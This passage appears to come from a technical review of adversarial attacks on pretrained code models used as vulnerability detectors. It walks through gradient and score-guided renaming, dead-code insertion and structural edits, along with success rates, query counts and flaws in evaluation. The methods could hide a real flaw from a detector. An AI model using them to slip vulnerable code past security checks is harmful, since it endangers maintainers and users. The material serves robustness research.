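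Paired tests depend heavily on correct labels. If the "vulnerable" version was never vulnerable, both versions are safe, and a detector that correctly labels both as safe fails the test. VulnPatchPairs is derived from Devign, which has many wrong labels, so a poor score on it may reflect those labels as well as a bad detector.

### Invalid edits and the size of an edit

An edit that breaks the program or removes the flaw has not hidden a vulnerability, even if the detector classifies the code as safe. Suppose edit A seemed to succeed on 210 of 700 functions, but 30 of those no longer compile. Counting these 30 as failed attacks lowers A's success rate from 30% to 25.7% (180 / 700). Sun and colleagues count renamings that fail to compile as failed attacks, along with refusals and unreadable replies. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) counts its own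 attack as successful only if the edited code passes static checks, which examine code without running it. If a paper does no such checking, its success rate is best read as an upper limit on the true rate.

A success rate is also easier to interpret if the paper reports how much the attack changed, though the same edit can look large or small depending on the measure. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses four measures, three of which are easy to calculate for `greet`. Renaming `buf` to `text` changes one of the function's two variables, an identifier change rate of 50%. It also changes 3 of the 30 tokens a C compiler would count, a token change rate of 10%. The edit distance is 12, because each of the three occurrences takes four single-character changes.

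Their fourth measure compares the numerical representations that CodeBERT computes for the original and the edited code. Its averages for attacks on three models were between 0.970 and 0.972, so it barely distinguished them. It also relies on a model that such edits are known to mislead, so it is a doubtful substitute for human judgement.

Larger edits do not reliably cause more damage. Xu and colleagues repeatedly inserted either unused calculations or branches that never run into the Google Code Jam programs. Each method made about 118 edits per program and left the code about 4.35 times as long. The median loss of F1 across ten detectors was 70.3 points for the calculations and 48.4 for the branches.

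### Counting queries

For black-box attacks, researchers also report how many times the attacker has to query the model, since queries cost money and large numbers of them may attract attention. Papers define this measure differently. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* divides all queries by the number of programs attacked. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a review of the field, describes an average over successful attacks only, and *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) counts the queries needed to reach the first success.

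Suppose an attack may send up to 1,000 queries for each of the 700 detected functions. It hides 210 of them after an average of 100 queries each and fails on the other 490 after using all 1,000. The average is 100 queries over successes, but (210 × 100 + 490 × 1,000) / 700 = 730 over all attacked functions. Comparing one attack's average over successes with another's average over all attacked functions could make one look about seven times as efficient when they are the same.

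Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three models, each fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities, detect clones or summarise code. The table gives averages over all nine combinations of model and task.

| Attack | Main edit | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random new names, many rounds | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | random new names, most influential variables first | 38.8% | 213 |
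| ACCENT | names with similar numerical representations | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | names that suit the surrounding code | 20.3% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | structural edits and dead code | 12.1% | 446 |

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates generally need more queries and produce less natural code. Their averages only weakly support the link between success and queries, because ALERT sent the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate. The attacks also had different limits on how long they could search and which names they could use, so the success rates don't show which search method is best.

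When Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to the names that ALERT generates, ALERT succeeded more often than MHM on CodeBERT in all three tasks they tested, and it needed fewer queries. This reverses the order in the table. The two studies used partly different tasks and data, but the reversal suggests that MHM leads in the table more because it can choose strange names than because it searches better.

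## How an attacker searches for an edit that works

An attacker can test only a tiny share of a program's possible edited versions, so they have to predict which ones are worth testing. With white-box access, they can use the model's gradients to do this. With black-box access, they have to rely on the model's outputs for earlier versions, on other programs, or on both.

### Following the gradient to a new name

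Training a model means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired one. DAMP, the attack by Yefet and colleagues, uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a variable's name. It treats the wrong answer the attacker wants as the desired one, so lowering the loss moves the model towards that answer.

A model normally finds a name's embedding by the name's position in the vocabulary, such as entry 512. This position has no useful derivative, because there is no entry 512.1. DAMP therefore writes the name as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the name's place and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same embedding as before, and the multiplication does have a derivative. One gradient calculation then produces a number for every name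 in the vocabulary. The attack takes a step against the gradient:

v′ = v − η × ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y)

Here v is the one-hot vector of the current name, J is the loss, θ is the model's weights, c is the program, y is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and η is the step size. The result v′ is no longer one-hot, so DAMP picks the name with the largest entry in v′.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four names, each with an embedding of two numbers. The attacker wants the model to answer "safe" for `greet`. According to the gradient, the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to the first number in the buffer's embedding and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The derivative for each name is twice the first number in its embedding, minus the second number.

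| Name | Embedding | Derivative | Entry in v | Entry in v′, with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| `text` | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| `len` | (0.1, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| `queue` | (−0.5, 0.8) | −1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

DAMP would choose `queue`. Based on the gradient, this rename should change the loss by −1.8 − 1.5 = −3.3, but that is exact only if the loss changes at the same rate all the way from one embedding to the other. The real change may be smaller, or the loss may even rise. DAMP therefore renames the variable and runs the model. If the model still doesn't give the desired answer, DAMP computes a new gradient from the new name and tries again, up to a fixed number of steps. It can also follow several of the best names at each step, which makes the search more thorough but slower, though it still took a few seconds at most.

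In the sorting function described earlier, this procedure renamed `array` to `ttypes`, which changed the model's prediction from "sort" to "contains". For an untargeted attack, DAMP steps in the direction that raises the loss for the correct answer. To attack with dead code, it declares an unused variable and searches for a name for it in the same way.

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP most extensively on code2vec, a model that uses paths through a Java method's syntax tree to predict the method's name from about 200,000 possibilities. They attacked only methods that the model had named correctly. Renaming one variable changed the prediction in 94% of cases, and adding one unused variable changed it in about 78%. They also tested targeted renaming, which aims to make the model predict a specific name, with ten target names. Success averaged 38.5% across the ten, ranging from 17.2% to the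 89.6% that the paper's abstract reports as "up to 89%".

Simpler methods also did well. With the same number of trials, random new names changed 65.9% of the predictions, so following the gradient added 28 points. Another baseline, also without gradients, used the variable names that occurred most exclusively with the target name in the training data. It beat DAMP for four of the ten targets, including the one where DAMP did best (91.0% against 89.6%). An attacker who knows the training data may therefore not need access to the weights, at least if the model has learned such direct associations between names and answers.

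DAMP was less successful against two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which had to choose the right variable to fill a blank in C# code. Untargeted renaming changed 42.0% of GGNN's correct answers and 16.5% of GNN-FiLM's, even though the search took more steps against GNN-FiLM. Yefet and colleagues suggest that the graph networks are more robust partly because they have more layers and far fewer parameters. The tasks also differ, since the graph networks had only two to five variables to choose from. A vulnerability detector can give only one wrong answer, so the 94% for code2vec is a poor estimate of how often the attack would succeed against one.

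Yang and colleagues argue that DAMP can't be used on CodeBERT, because CodeBERT splits names into pieces and has no one-hot vector for a whole name. That claim seems too strong. The two graph networks read names character by character, and DAMP attacked them by computing the gradient over characters. The same calculation could score the pieces of a name in CodeBERT, although the attack would then have to assemble a legal name from them.

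### Choosing where to edit and what to write

DAMP's gradient step finds a new name for one chosen variable. Srikant and colleagues also use gradients to decide which places to change. In the notation introduced earlier, z marks the selected places and u holds the new tokens, and the attack looks for the z and u that minimise

ℓ((1 − z) · P + z · u)

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the model's answer gets worse.

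Since z and u contain only zeros and ones, the search can't change them gradually. Srikant and colleagues therefore allow fractions during the search and use projected gradient descent, a method that had already worked well against image classifiers. The method takes a step against the gradient and then moves to the nearest point within the limits. For example, if the attacker may change only one place and a step gives `buf` a value of 0.9 and `name` a value of 0.5, the total is 1.4, so the method subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.7 and 0.3. When the search ends, the attack treats the fractions as probabilities and draws edits from them, so it is more likely to rename `buf` than `name`. It draws the new tokens in the same way.

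During the search, the model receives a blend of the original and new tokens that no real program contains. The attack may therefore find a blend that fools the model but then sample an edit that does not. This is another example of the gap between feature space and problem space.

The best place to edit and the best text to write there depend on each other. Srikant and colleagues first adjusted both together, but this search can settle on a poor solution. Their alternating version improves the choice of places with the text fixed, then the text with the places fixed. Each round takes twice as much computation, but in their experiments this version reached a good solution sooner. They also propose randomised smoothing, which evens out abrupt changes in the loss so that the gradient is a better guide.

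Srikant and colleagues tested the attack on models that summarise Python and Java programs. Against one type of model, its success rate was 52% higher than that of an earlier attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which chose where to edit at random. This is a relative gain, which would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. Optimising only the choice of where to edit also made the attack more successful. In one example, renaming a randomly chosen variable had no effect on the prediction, but giving the same new name to the variable that the method selected changed it.

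### Using the model's scores

Without gradients, an attacker can still submit an edited program and see how the score changes. MHM, a renaming attack from 2020, does this with a sampling method called Metropolis–Hastings. According to Yang and colleagues, in each round MHM picks a variable, picks a new name at random from a large collection, and decides whether to keep the change.

The last stage sometimes keeps a change that makes the attack less effective, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Suppose the search favours programs in proportion to the model's probability for "safe". It always keeps a rename that raises this probability for `greet` from 0.09 to 0.26. If the next rename lowers it to 0.13, the search keeps that change with probability 0.13 / 0.26, or 50%.

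ALERT, the attack that chooses names to suit the surrounding code, uses its first queries to find out which variables matter. It hides one occurrence of a variable at a time behind a placeholder and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Suppose the detector gives `greet` a probability of 0.91 for "vulnerable", and hiding the three occurrences of `buf` one by one lowers this to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.86. The drops are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.05, which add up to an importance of 0.22. If the drops for the two occurrences of `name` add up to only 0.05, ALERT starts with `buf`. Adding up the drops favours variables that occur often, which makes sense because a rename changes every occurrence.

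ALERT then tries every candidate name for that variable. If none changes the answer, it keeps the one that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next variable. This greedy search is fast but can miss combinations. Suppose that the detector's threshold is 0.5 and that four versions of `greet` have these scores:

| New name for `buf` | `name` unchanged | `name` becomes `user` |
|---|---|---|
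| `text` | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| `queue` | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The greedy search chooses `queue` because 0.70 is lower than 0.74. It therefore never tests `text` together with `user`, the only version in the table that the detector would classify as safe.

When the greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps several versions of the program at once. The first versions each rename a single variable, using the best name that the greedy search found for it. The algorithm then combines versions, for example by taking `queue` from one and `user` from another. It also makes random replacements, such as `text` for `queue`, which could produce the combination that the greedy search missed. After each round, it keeps the versions that most lower the probability of the correct answer.

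Yang and colleagues measured what each stage contributes. On the Devign vulnerability-detection data, the greedy search alone changed 49.4% of CodeBERT's correct answers, and adding the genetic algorithm raised this to 53.6%. For GraphCodeBERT, the figures were 72.0% and 77.0%. MHM, when limited to the same candidate names, changed 35.7% for CodeBERT and 55.2% for GraphCodeBERT. Overall, the greedy search sent 82.6% fewer queries than MHM, and the complete attack sent 49.6% fewer. The genetic algorithm therefore nearly tripled the number of queries for a gain of four to five percentage points on Devign. This may be worthwhile for someone testing a model on their own computer, but less so for an attacker who has to limit queries.

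### Searching among similar names

ALERT has to test each candidate name on the target model, so it considers only a short list. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, instead collect many variable names from existing code and predict which are worth testing. Their attack, RNNS, uses a separate model to turn each name into a vector, so that similar names lie close together.

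RNNS first replaces each variable in turn with several short names and measures how much the target model's probabilities vary. It starts with the variable that causes the most variation. For this variable, it remembers the best name so far and the one before it, and looks for new names further along in the same direction:

Δ = E(current name) − E(previous name)

s = (1 − α) × (old s) + α × Δ

next search point = E(current name) + s

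E(·) is a name's vector, s is a running average of the moves so far, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest move gets. Suppose RNNS, using the vectors from the DAMP example, has just gone from `text` at (0.2, 0.4) to `queue` at (−0.5, 0.8). The latest move is (−0.7, 0.4). If α is 0.5 and there are no earlier moves, s is (−0.35, 0.2) and the next search point is (−0.85, 1.0). RNNS tests the names nearest to this point, leaving out any that differ too much from the original in meaning or length.

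Zhang and colleagues tested RNNS on 18 combinations of model and task, using CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. It succeeded more often than MHM and ALERT in all 18, but needed the fewest queries in only eight. RNNS depends on the assumption that a direction that has lowered the score will keep lowering it. The results are consistent with this, but RNNS also had many more names to choose from than ALERT. Giving both attacks the same names to choose from would show how much of the gain comes from the search.

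ALERT tries only a short list of ordinary names, so it has fewer chances to fool a model. This probably helps explain its low average success rate (20.32%) in the 2023 comparison by Du and colleagues. They also developed BeamAttack, which keeps a fixed number of promising versions of the code at each step, whereas a greedy search keeps one. ITGen, a renaming attack from 2025, chooses the next name to test by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far.

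### Borrowing from programs with a different answer

CODA finds possible edits by comparing the original program with similar programs for which the model gives a different answer. Tian and colleagues reason that the differences between two such programs probably include something that affects the model. CODA can copy some of these differences, such as names and types of loop, into the original program without changing what it does.

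The attack first assumes that the model is most likely to switch to the answer it ranks second. It then collects programs from the training set that the model correctly classifies with that answer. Finally, it hides all variable names and keeps the programs most similar to the one under attack. For `greet`, these would be safe functions with a similar structure.

CODA next makes the structure of the program more like that of these reference programs. If the references contain 30 `for` loops and 70 `while` loops, for example, CODA converts each `for` loop in the program under attack into a `while` loop with a probability of 70%. It treats branches, calculations and constants in the same way, generates several versions and continues with the one most similar to the references, without querying the model about any of them. Finally, CODA replaces variable names with names from the references,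 starting with the most similar pairs, and queries the model after each change.

On the Devign data, CODA changed 89.6% of CodeBERT's correct answers and 94.7% of GraphCodeBERT's. Tian and colleagues compared CODA with ALERT and CARROT. CARROT renames variables and adds dead code, guided by gradients and by changes in the model's predictions. Across five tasks, CODA called CodeBERT 65.7% fewer times than CARROT and 78.6% fewer times than ALERT. Across all 15 combinations of model and task, the experiments took 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT.

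These gains depend on access to the training set. A researcher testing a published model has it, but someone trying to get past a company's private detector usually doesn't. Public code might serve as a substitute, though Tian and colleagues deliberately chose references from the training set.

### Combining structural edits and new names

*HogVul* searches over names and syntax with a particle swarm. Like a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm works on many candidates at once. Each candidate moves partly towards the best version it has reached and partly towards the best version any candidate has reached.

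*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, from September 2026, introduces STRIKE, which uses a language model to write structural edits for each program. STRIKE divides the program into small blocks and uses the language model to generate several versions of each block. It discards versions with syntax errors and tests combinations of the others on the target model, favouring versions that a pre-trained model rates as most similar to the original.

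STRIKE starts by adding dead code, then rewrites loops and conditions, then reorders statements that don't depend on each other. Each stage begins with the best version from the one before, and the attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes. If structural edits are not enough, STRIKE renames variables and functions. It collects names from programs that are very different from the one under attack, but for each variable it tests only those that resemble the original. At each step it makes the rename that lowers the score most. Like MHM, it can continue for a while through changes that don't help.

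In the main experiments, STRIKE attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. In vulnerability detection, it changed 97.9% to 98.9% of their correct answers. It took an average of 1,505 queries per function against CodeBERT, 1,409 against CodeGPT and 698 against CodeT5. It also sent an average of 3.7 requests per function to OpenChat-3.5, the language model that writes the edits, which ran on the researchers' own computer. With GPT-5-nano instead, the attack on CodeGPT needed about three-quarters fewer queries (332), but its success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

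Renaming variables and making structural edits both helped STRIKE succeed, but renaming contributed more. Across the study's three tasks (detecting vulnerabilities, detecting clones and summarising code), STRIKE's average success rate against CodeBERT was 77.0%. It fell to 63.0% without the structural edits and to 28.9% without renaming. The ranking was the same for CodeGPT and CodeT5.

STRIKE also worked against two newer models. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, it changed 99.96% of the model's correct answers with an average of 806 queries, while CODA changed 96.2% with an average of 1,549. The Qwen model is small by current standards, and only 61.9% of its answers were correct before the attack.

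It is unclear which dataset the vulnerability results come from. The paper names Juliet, a collection of test programs for checking analysis tools. But the training, validation and test sets have 21,854, 2,732 and 2,732 functions, and CodeBERT's accuracy is 63.76%. All four numbers are identical to those Yang and colleagues report for Devign, and two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to match this closely.

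STRIKE's developers tested its edits by running the programs. They report that they could run about 88% of the functions and that over 98% of the edited versions gave the same result as the original, including the same type of error where there was a flaw. This would be better evidence than most attack studies offer, but it depends on complete Juliet programs, and Devign contains only isolated functions. Until the developers clarify which data they used, the test only weakly supports the claim that the flaws survived.

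### What the attacker needs to know

The attacks differ in the feedback they require from the target model and in what else the attacker must have.

| Attack | Edits | Feedback from the target model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | one new name or one unused variable | gradients | none |
| Srikant and colleagues | new names and inserted statements | gradients | none |
| MHM | new names | scores | a list of names |
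| ALERT | new names | scores | a pre-trained model that suggests names |
| RNNS | new names | scores | names from existing code and a model that turns them into vectors |
| CODA | structural edits and new names | the two most likely answers | the training set |
| STRIKE | dead code, structural edits and new names | scores | a language model and a collection of programs |

STRIKE's collection of programs came from the same benchmark as the target model's training data, excluding the test set. "Black-box" therefore describes only the attacker's access to the model, and the attacker may still know a lot about its data.

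MHM, ALERT, RNNS and STRIKE use the model's scores to guide their searches, so they would lack that guidance with label-only access. CODA could probably be adapted to label-only access for a detector with two possible answers, because the detector's second choice is then always the other answer, and CODA's search checks only whether the answer has changed. *SVulAttack* is a label-only attack that uses the similarity between statements to guide its search.

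A surrogate model would give the attacker unlimited queries and scores, but the evidence is mixed on whether edits that fool one model also fool another. In tests by Quiring and colleagues, most of the programs that fooled the surrogate also fooled the original model. Yefet and colleagues, however, found no significant sign that DAMP's edits transferred between models trained on the same data. They also found that an edit made for one program generally failed on another.

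STRIKE's search uses the correct label of each program, and the STRIKE paper describes its experiments as offline testing, not as an attack on a real service. Needing the label is a minor restriction for someone hiding a flaw, because that person already knows the code is vulnerable. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, because a project would easily notice a contributor who submitted 1,500 versions of the same function.

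### Whether the success rates are comparable

Several of these attacks have results for CodeBERT on the same two tasks.

| Attack | Vulnerability detection | Clone detection | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 33.7% | 20.8% | Tian and colleagues |
| MHM, with ALERT's names | 35.7% | 20.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| ALERT | 53.6% | 27.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| CODA | 89.6% | 44.7% | Tian and colleagues |
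| STRIKE | 98.9% | 42.0% | *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* |

A difference of a few points between two papers is not evidence that one attack is better. CODA scores higher than STRIKE at clone detection in the table, but when STRIKE's developers ran both attacks, STRIKE succeeded more often on every model and task, so CODA must have scored below STRIKE's 42.0% in their experiment. They used the same benchmark and type of model, but trained their own copy and ran CODA themselves.

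Query counts are even less consistent between papers. Tian and colleagues found that CODA needed fewer queries than ALERT on every task, but in the vulnerability experiments with STRIKE, CODA needed the most queries of the three attacks and ALERT the fewest.

An attack's success rate also depends heavily on its target. In the study by Yang and colleagues, ALERT's success ranged from 8.0% against GraphCodeBERT's clone detector to 77.0% against its vulnerability detector. All five attacks in the table succeeded more often against vulnerability detectors than against clone detectors. One likely reason is that CodeBERT is right about 97% of the time on clones but only 64% of the time on vulnerabilities, where always answering "safe" would score about 54%. Many of its correct answers on vulnerabilities may be close to the decision threshold or correct by chance, and a small change can reverse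 them. A success rate near 100% against such a detector reflects the detector's weakness as much as the quality of the search.

These success rates also count changes in both directions, including safe functions that the model wrongly flags after the edit, which don't help an attacker hide a flaw. STRIKE's results are available for each direction separately. Against CodeBERT, it hid 99.2% of the 905 vulnerable functions that the model had detected (the conditional attack success rate defined earlier) and made the model flag 98.5% of the 837 functions it had correctly classified as safe.

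To compare the searches themselves, researchers would have to run them on the same trained model, with the same allowed edits and query limit, and include random edits as a baseline.

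## How fine-tuned and graph-based detectors respond

Risse and Böhme applied 11 edits to whole test sets, without searching for harmful edits, and measured how far the detectors' scores fell. They also tested whether training on edited code prepares a detector for edits it has not seen.

The six fine-tuned models were all transformers that read a function as a sequence of tokens. Five ranked high on the public leaderboard for the Devign data: UniXcoder, CodeBERT, VulBERTa, PLBART and CoTexT. CoTexT is a somewhat larger model pre-trained on several coding tasks at once. The sixth model was GraphCodeBERT.

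Besides Devign, the experiments used the dataset of VulDeePecker, an earlier detector. This dataset has 61,600 samples of C and C++ code, about 29% of them vulnerable, mostly with buffer errors or faulty resource management. Risse and Böhme report accuracy for Devign and F1 for VulDeePecker, where vulnerable samples are the minority.

### Training on one edit and testing on another

The procedure has four steps:

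1. Train a detector on unedited functions and test it on unedited functions.
2. Apply one edit to every test function and test the same detector again.
3. Apply that edit to every training function as well, train a new detector, and test it on the edited test set.
4. Test the new detector on test sets that contain each of the other edits instead.

Risse and Böhme repeated this for all 11 edits and averaged the results. The last step therefore covers 11 × 10 = 110 combinations for each detector and dataset.

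If an edit adds a comment to every function, a detector trained on the edited functions may learn only to ignore comments. This helps in step 3 but not when the test set has renamed parameters. A detector that has learned to track data copied into a buffer should handle both edits. Earlier studies mostly trained and tested on similar edits, such as two ways of choosing new variable names, and found an improvement.

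The table gives the results for Devign. The middle columns show the change from the unedited score, in percentage points. The last column shows results from a separate test on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions.

| Detector | Accuracy on unedited code | Edit in test set only | Same edit in training | Different edit in training | Accuracy on vulnerable and repaired pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
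| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 | 41.4% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 | 50.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | 34.2% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 29.4% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | 52.7% |
| PLBART | 63.3% | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | 52.4% |
| Average | 65.7% | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 | 43.4% |

On Devign, the edits lowered the detectors' accuracy by an average of 2.5 points (0.025). Always answering "safe" scores about 54% on this dataset, so the edits removed roughly a fifth of the detectors' advantage over that rule. On VulDeePecker, the edits lowered F1 by an average of 4.3 points (0.043).

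Training on the same edit restored 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit increased the average loss in performance to 3.2 points on Devign and 5.9 on VulDeePecker, which Risse and Böhme report as increases of 30.2% and 77.5%.

Those percentages average the individual detectors' ratios, so a detector that had lost very little can dominate them. For example, CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. After training on a different edit, GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better on VulDeePecker, but all six detectors did worse on Devign. This is strong evidence that training on one edit gives no general protection, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

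The design of the test may explain some of the harm. Step 3 edits every training function, so the new detector is never trained on unedited code. The test functions in step 4 both lack the edit used in training and contain an unfamiliar one. Risse and Böhme also trained detectors on a random mixture of edits that excluded the one in the test set, which restored part of the lost accuracy. They had expected some recovery because several of their edits are similar, such as those that add different kinds of comment.

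The 11 edits differed greatly in their effect on Devign accuracy. Adding spaces, renaming the function or its parameters, and deleting comments each cost about one point or less. Three edits did much more damage, depending on the detector:

- Reordering the function's parameters cost 2.3 to 10.6 points.
- Adding another function and calling it cost 1.8 to 18.1 points.
- Adding code from the training set as a comment cost 2.1 to 11.5 points.

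An edit can lower accuracy by removing a feature the detector relies on or by adding one it uses as evidence. Putting code in a comment probably does the second, since it leaves the original statements unchanged. A simple comment hurt UniXcoder much more than the other detectors, and moving the code into a separate function had a large effect only on CodeBERT.

Renaming had little effect in Risse and Böhme's test, but the attack by Yang and colleagues used ordinary-looking names to change 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct answers on the same dataset. Risse and Böhme gave the parameters random names, whereas Yang and colleagues searched for names that would change each answer. Risse and Böhme's measure also lets newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. A detector can therefore score about the same after random renaming even if chosen names would easily change its answers.

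### Telling a flaw from its repair

The last column of the table comes from VulnPatchPairs, which pairs each vulnerable Devign function with its repaired version. Risse and Böhme built it from the commit that Devign records for each function. The detectors trained on Devign averaged 43.4% on it, worse than random guessing.

Because giving both versions the same answer scores 50%, accuracy falls below that only if the detector gets more pairs completely wrong than completely right:

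accuracy = 50% + (share of pairs fully right − share fully wrong) / 2

CodeBERT's accuracy was 29.4%, which means the share of pairs it got entirely wrong exceeds the share it got entirely right by 41.2 percentage points. It therefore labelled the vulnerable version safe and the repaired version vulnerable in at least 41% of the pairs. Random mistakes would make the two shares roughly equal, so the repaired versions probably have some property in common that CodeBERT associates with vulnerable code. That property could be a side effect of how the dataset was assembled, or something that repairs often add, such as extra checks.

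Training on the pairs helped only a little. Detectors trained this way averaged 59.8% on new pairs and 55.9% on the ordinary Devign test set. Risse and Böhme point out that 55.9% is better than random guessing, but it is less than two points above the score for always answering "safe".

Together, the two results suggest that the detectors rely heavily on features that accompany the label "vulnerable" in the training data but are unrelated to the flaw. Two other explanations each account for only one result. A detector that recognises flaws but is confused by unusual code would do worse after the edits, but this would not explain why it misses repairs, since the repaired functions are ordinary code from the same two projects. Insensitivity to small changes of any kind would explain the missed repairs but not the losses under edits. The tests do not identify the features the detectors rely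 on, nor do they show that every correct warning is a coincidence.

Devign's wrong labels make the size of the problem uncertain. If a share p of the pairs contains a real flaw and its complete repair, and both versions are safe in the rest, a perfect detector scores (1 + p) / 2. In the hand checks, 24%, 47% or 68% of the labels were correct, so the best possible score could be 62%, 73.5% or 84%. The 59.8% that detectors reached after training on pairs may be close to that limit or far below it. But such wrong labels cannot pull a perfect detector's score below 50%, so they do not explain CodeBERT's 29.4%.

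### Structural edits against graph networks

A graph network that stored no names at its nodes would give the same answer after any consistent renaming. Most graph networks do store names, but renaming still doesn't change the edges of their graphs. Rath and colleagues therefore designed their 2025 attack, NATGVD, around edits that change the graph's structure.

They had two reasons to expect such edits to work. In a graph network, changing an edge changes what nearby nodes receive from their neighbours, and each round of updates spreads the difference. Edits to conditions and loops are also likely to affect code the detector relies on, because these statements decide whether other lines run. A detector trained to ignore irrelevant code could discard a dead branch, but not a condition that controls whether data is copied.

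The rules split long assignments into steps, write out shorthand such as `+=`, and convert loops in either direction. They also negate, split and reorder conditions. The attacker sees only the detector's final answer and can keep trying variants. An attack on a function counts as a success if at least one variant gets past the detector.

Rath and colleagues attacked three graph networks, along with UniXcoder and LineVul, the detector based on CodeBERT. Two of the graph networks, the Devign network and ReVeal, read code property graphs, which combine the syntax tree with control flow and data flow. The third, ReGVD, builds its own graph and fills the nodes with numerical representations from GraphCodeBERT.

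| Target | Dataset | Evasion rate, one edit at one place | Evasion rate, all edits and combinations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign network | Devign | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| ReVeal | Devign | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Devign | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| UniXcoder | BigVul | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | BigVul | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Rath and colleagues conclude that graph networks are more susceptible to these edits than the other two models. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the dataset changes along with the type of detector. Detectors on Devign are often barely better than guessing, so many of their scores may lie close to the decision threshold. LineVul performs far better on BigVul, partly because that dataset contains copied functions and misleading labels. Testing all five detectors on the same data would separate the effect of detector type from that of the dataset.

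The success rates also seem to leave out functions that no rule could edit. Against ReGVD, negating a condition succeeded 29.9% of the time, more than the 27.7% for all single edits together, which could not happen if both rates covered the same functions. The rules applied to only 31% to 63% of the detected functions, so a success rate of 53.0% among editable functions would mean that the attack hid between 16% and 33% of all the vulnerable functions that ReVeal had detected.

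Negating a condition was the only single edit that fooled all five detectors, with success rates from 1.6% against LineVul to 49.2% against ReVeal. This edit swaps whole branches, which fits the expectation that structure matters. But a much smaller change, reordering a comparison (turning `a < b` into `b > a`), also succeeded against ReVeal 46.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% against the Devign network and 5.0% against ReGVD. Reordering leaves control flow and data flow unchanged, so ReVeal's high evasion rates may reflect general instability more than a particular weakness to structural change.

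Rath and colleagues compared how much their structural edits and earlier renaming attacks changed the graphs, but they did not compare success rates on the same detectors. The study therefore does not show that structural edits work better than renaming against graph networks. The earlier attacks need the detector's scores, which the attacker in this study cannot see, but Rath and colleagues could still have used random renaming as a baseline.

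In a survey, ten people with a background in computing or software engineering all found short examples of the individual rules natural, though several said they would not write some of them themselves. On average, however, the attack doubled the number of lines and more than doubled a standard measure of the number of paths through a function. The participants did not see combinations of edits, so their answers are weak evidence of how a reviewer would react to the most heavily edited functions.

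### Detectors that withstand some edits

UniXcoder did much better in a 2025 study of pre-trained models by Li and colleagues, which shares three authors with the graph-network attack paper. They fine-tuned detectors on a version of PrimeVul and then edited its 23,144 test functions in four ways, by negating conditions, splitting conditions, reversing comparisons and converting loops. Applying each edit at one place at a time produced 48,182 edited functions. UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average.

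The other results varied more by edit. Averaged over the models tested, splitting conditions lowered performance by 1.3% and negating them lowered it by 15.8%. The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe functions labelled safe. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, and the study's smaller detectors scored between 72% and 78% on unedited functions. A loss of 15.8% would remove about half of such a detector's advantage over guessing, or more if the figure means percentage points.

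Li and colleagues suggest that negation does so much damage because it moves blocks of code and can separate statements connected by data flow. They attribute UniXcoder's stability to contrastive learning, a pre-training step that teaches the model to represent different versions of the same input similarly. This is plausible, but they did not test a copy of UniXcoder trained without that step.

On Devign, UniXcoder had the largest average loss of the six detectors that Risse and Böhme tested, and the attack by Rath and colleagues evaded it in up to 13.5% of cases. These results are compatible because the 0.1% figure covers only rewrites of conditions and loops, whereas Risse and Böhme mostly inserted or moved text. They found UniXcoder unusually sensitive to an added comment.

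The measures also differ. The 0.1% is an average, so newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, whereas the attack counts as successful on a function if any one variant evades the detector.

Li and colleagues also replaced all variables, parameters and text strings with numbered placeholders. Balanced accuracy fell by only about one point on average. The detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities, so names had contributed to both false alarms and correct detections. The small average loss is consistent with the weak effect of random renaming on Devign.

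Formatting mattered more than the Devign experiments suggested. PDBERT, a transformer pre-trained to predict control and data dependencies, was the best of the small detectors on unedited code. It had been fine-tuned on code with line breaks, and its performance fell by about 6.9% when Li and colleagues removed them from the test functions.

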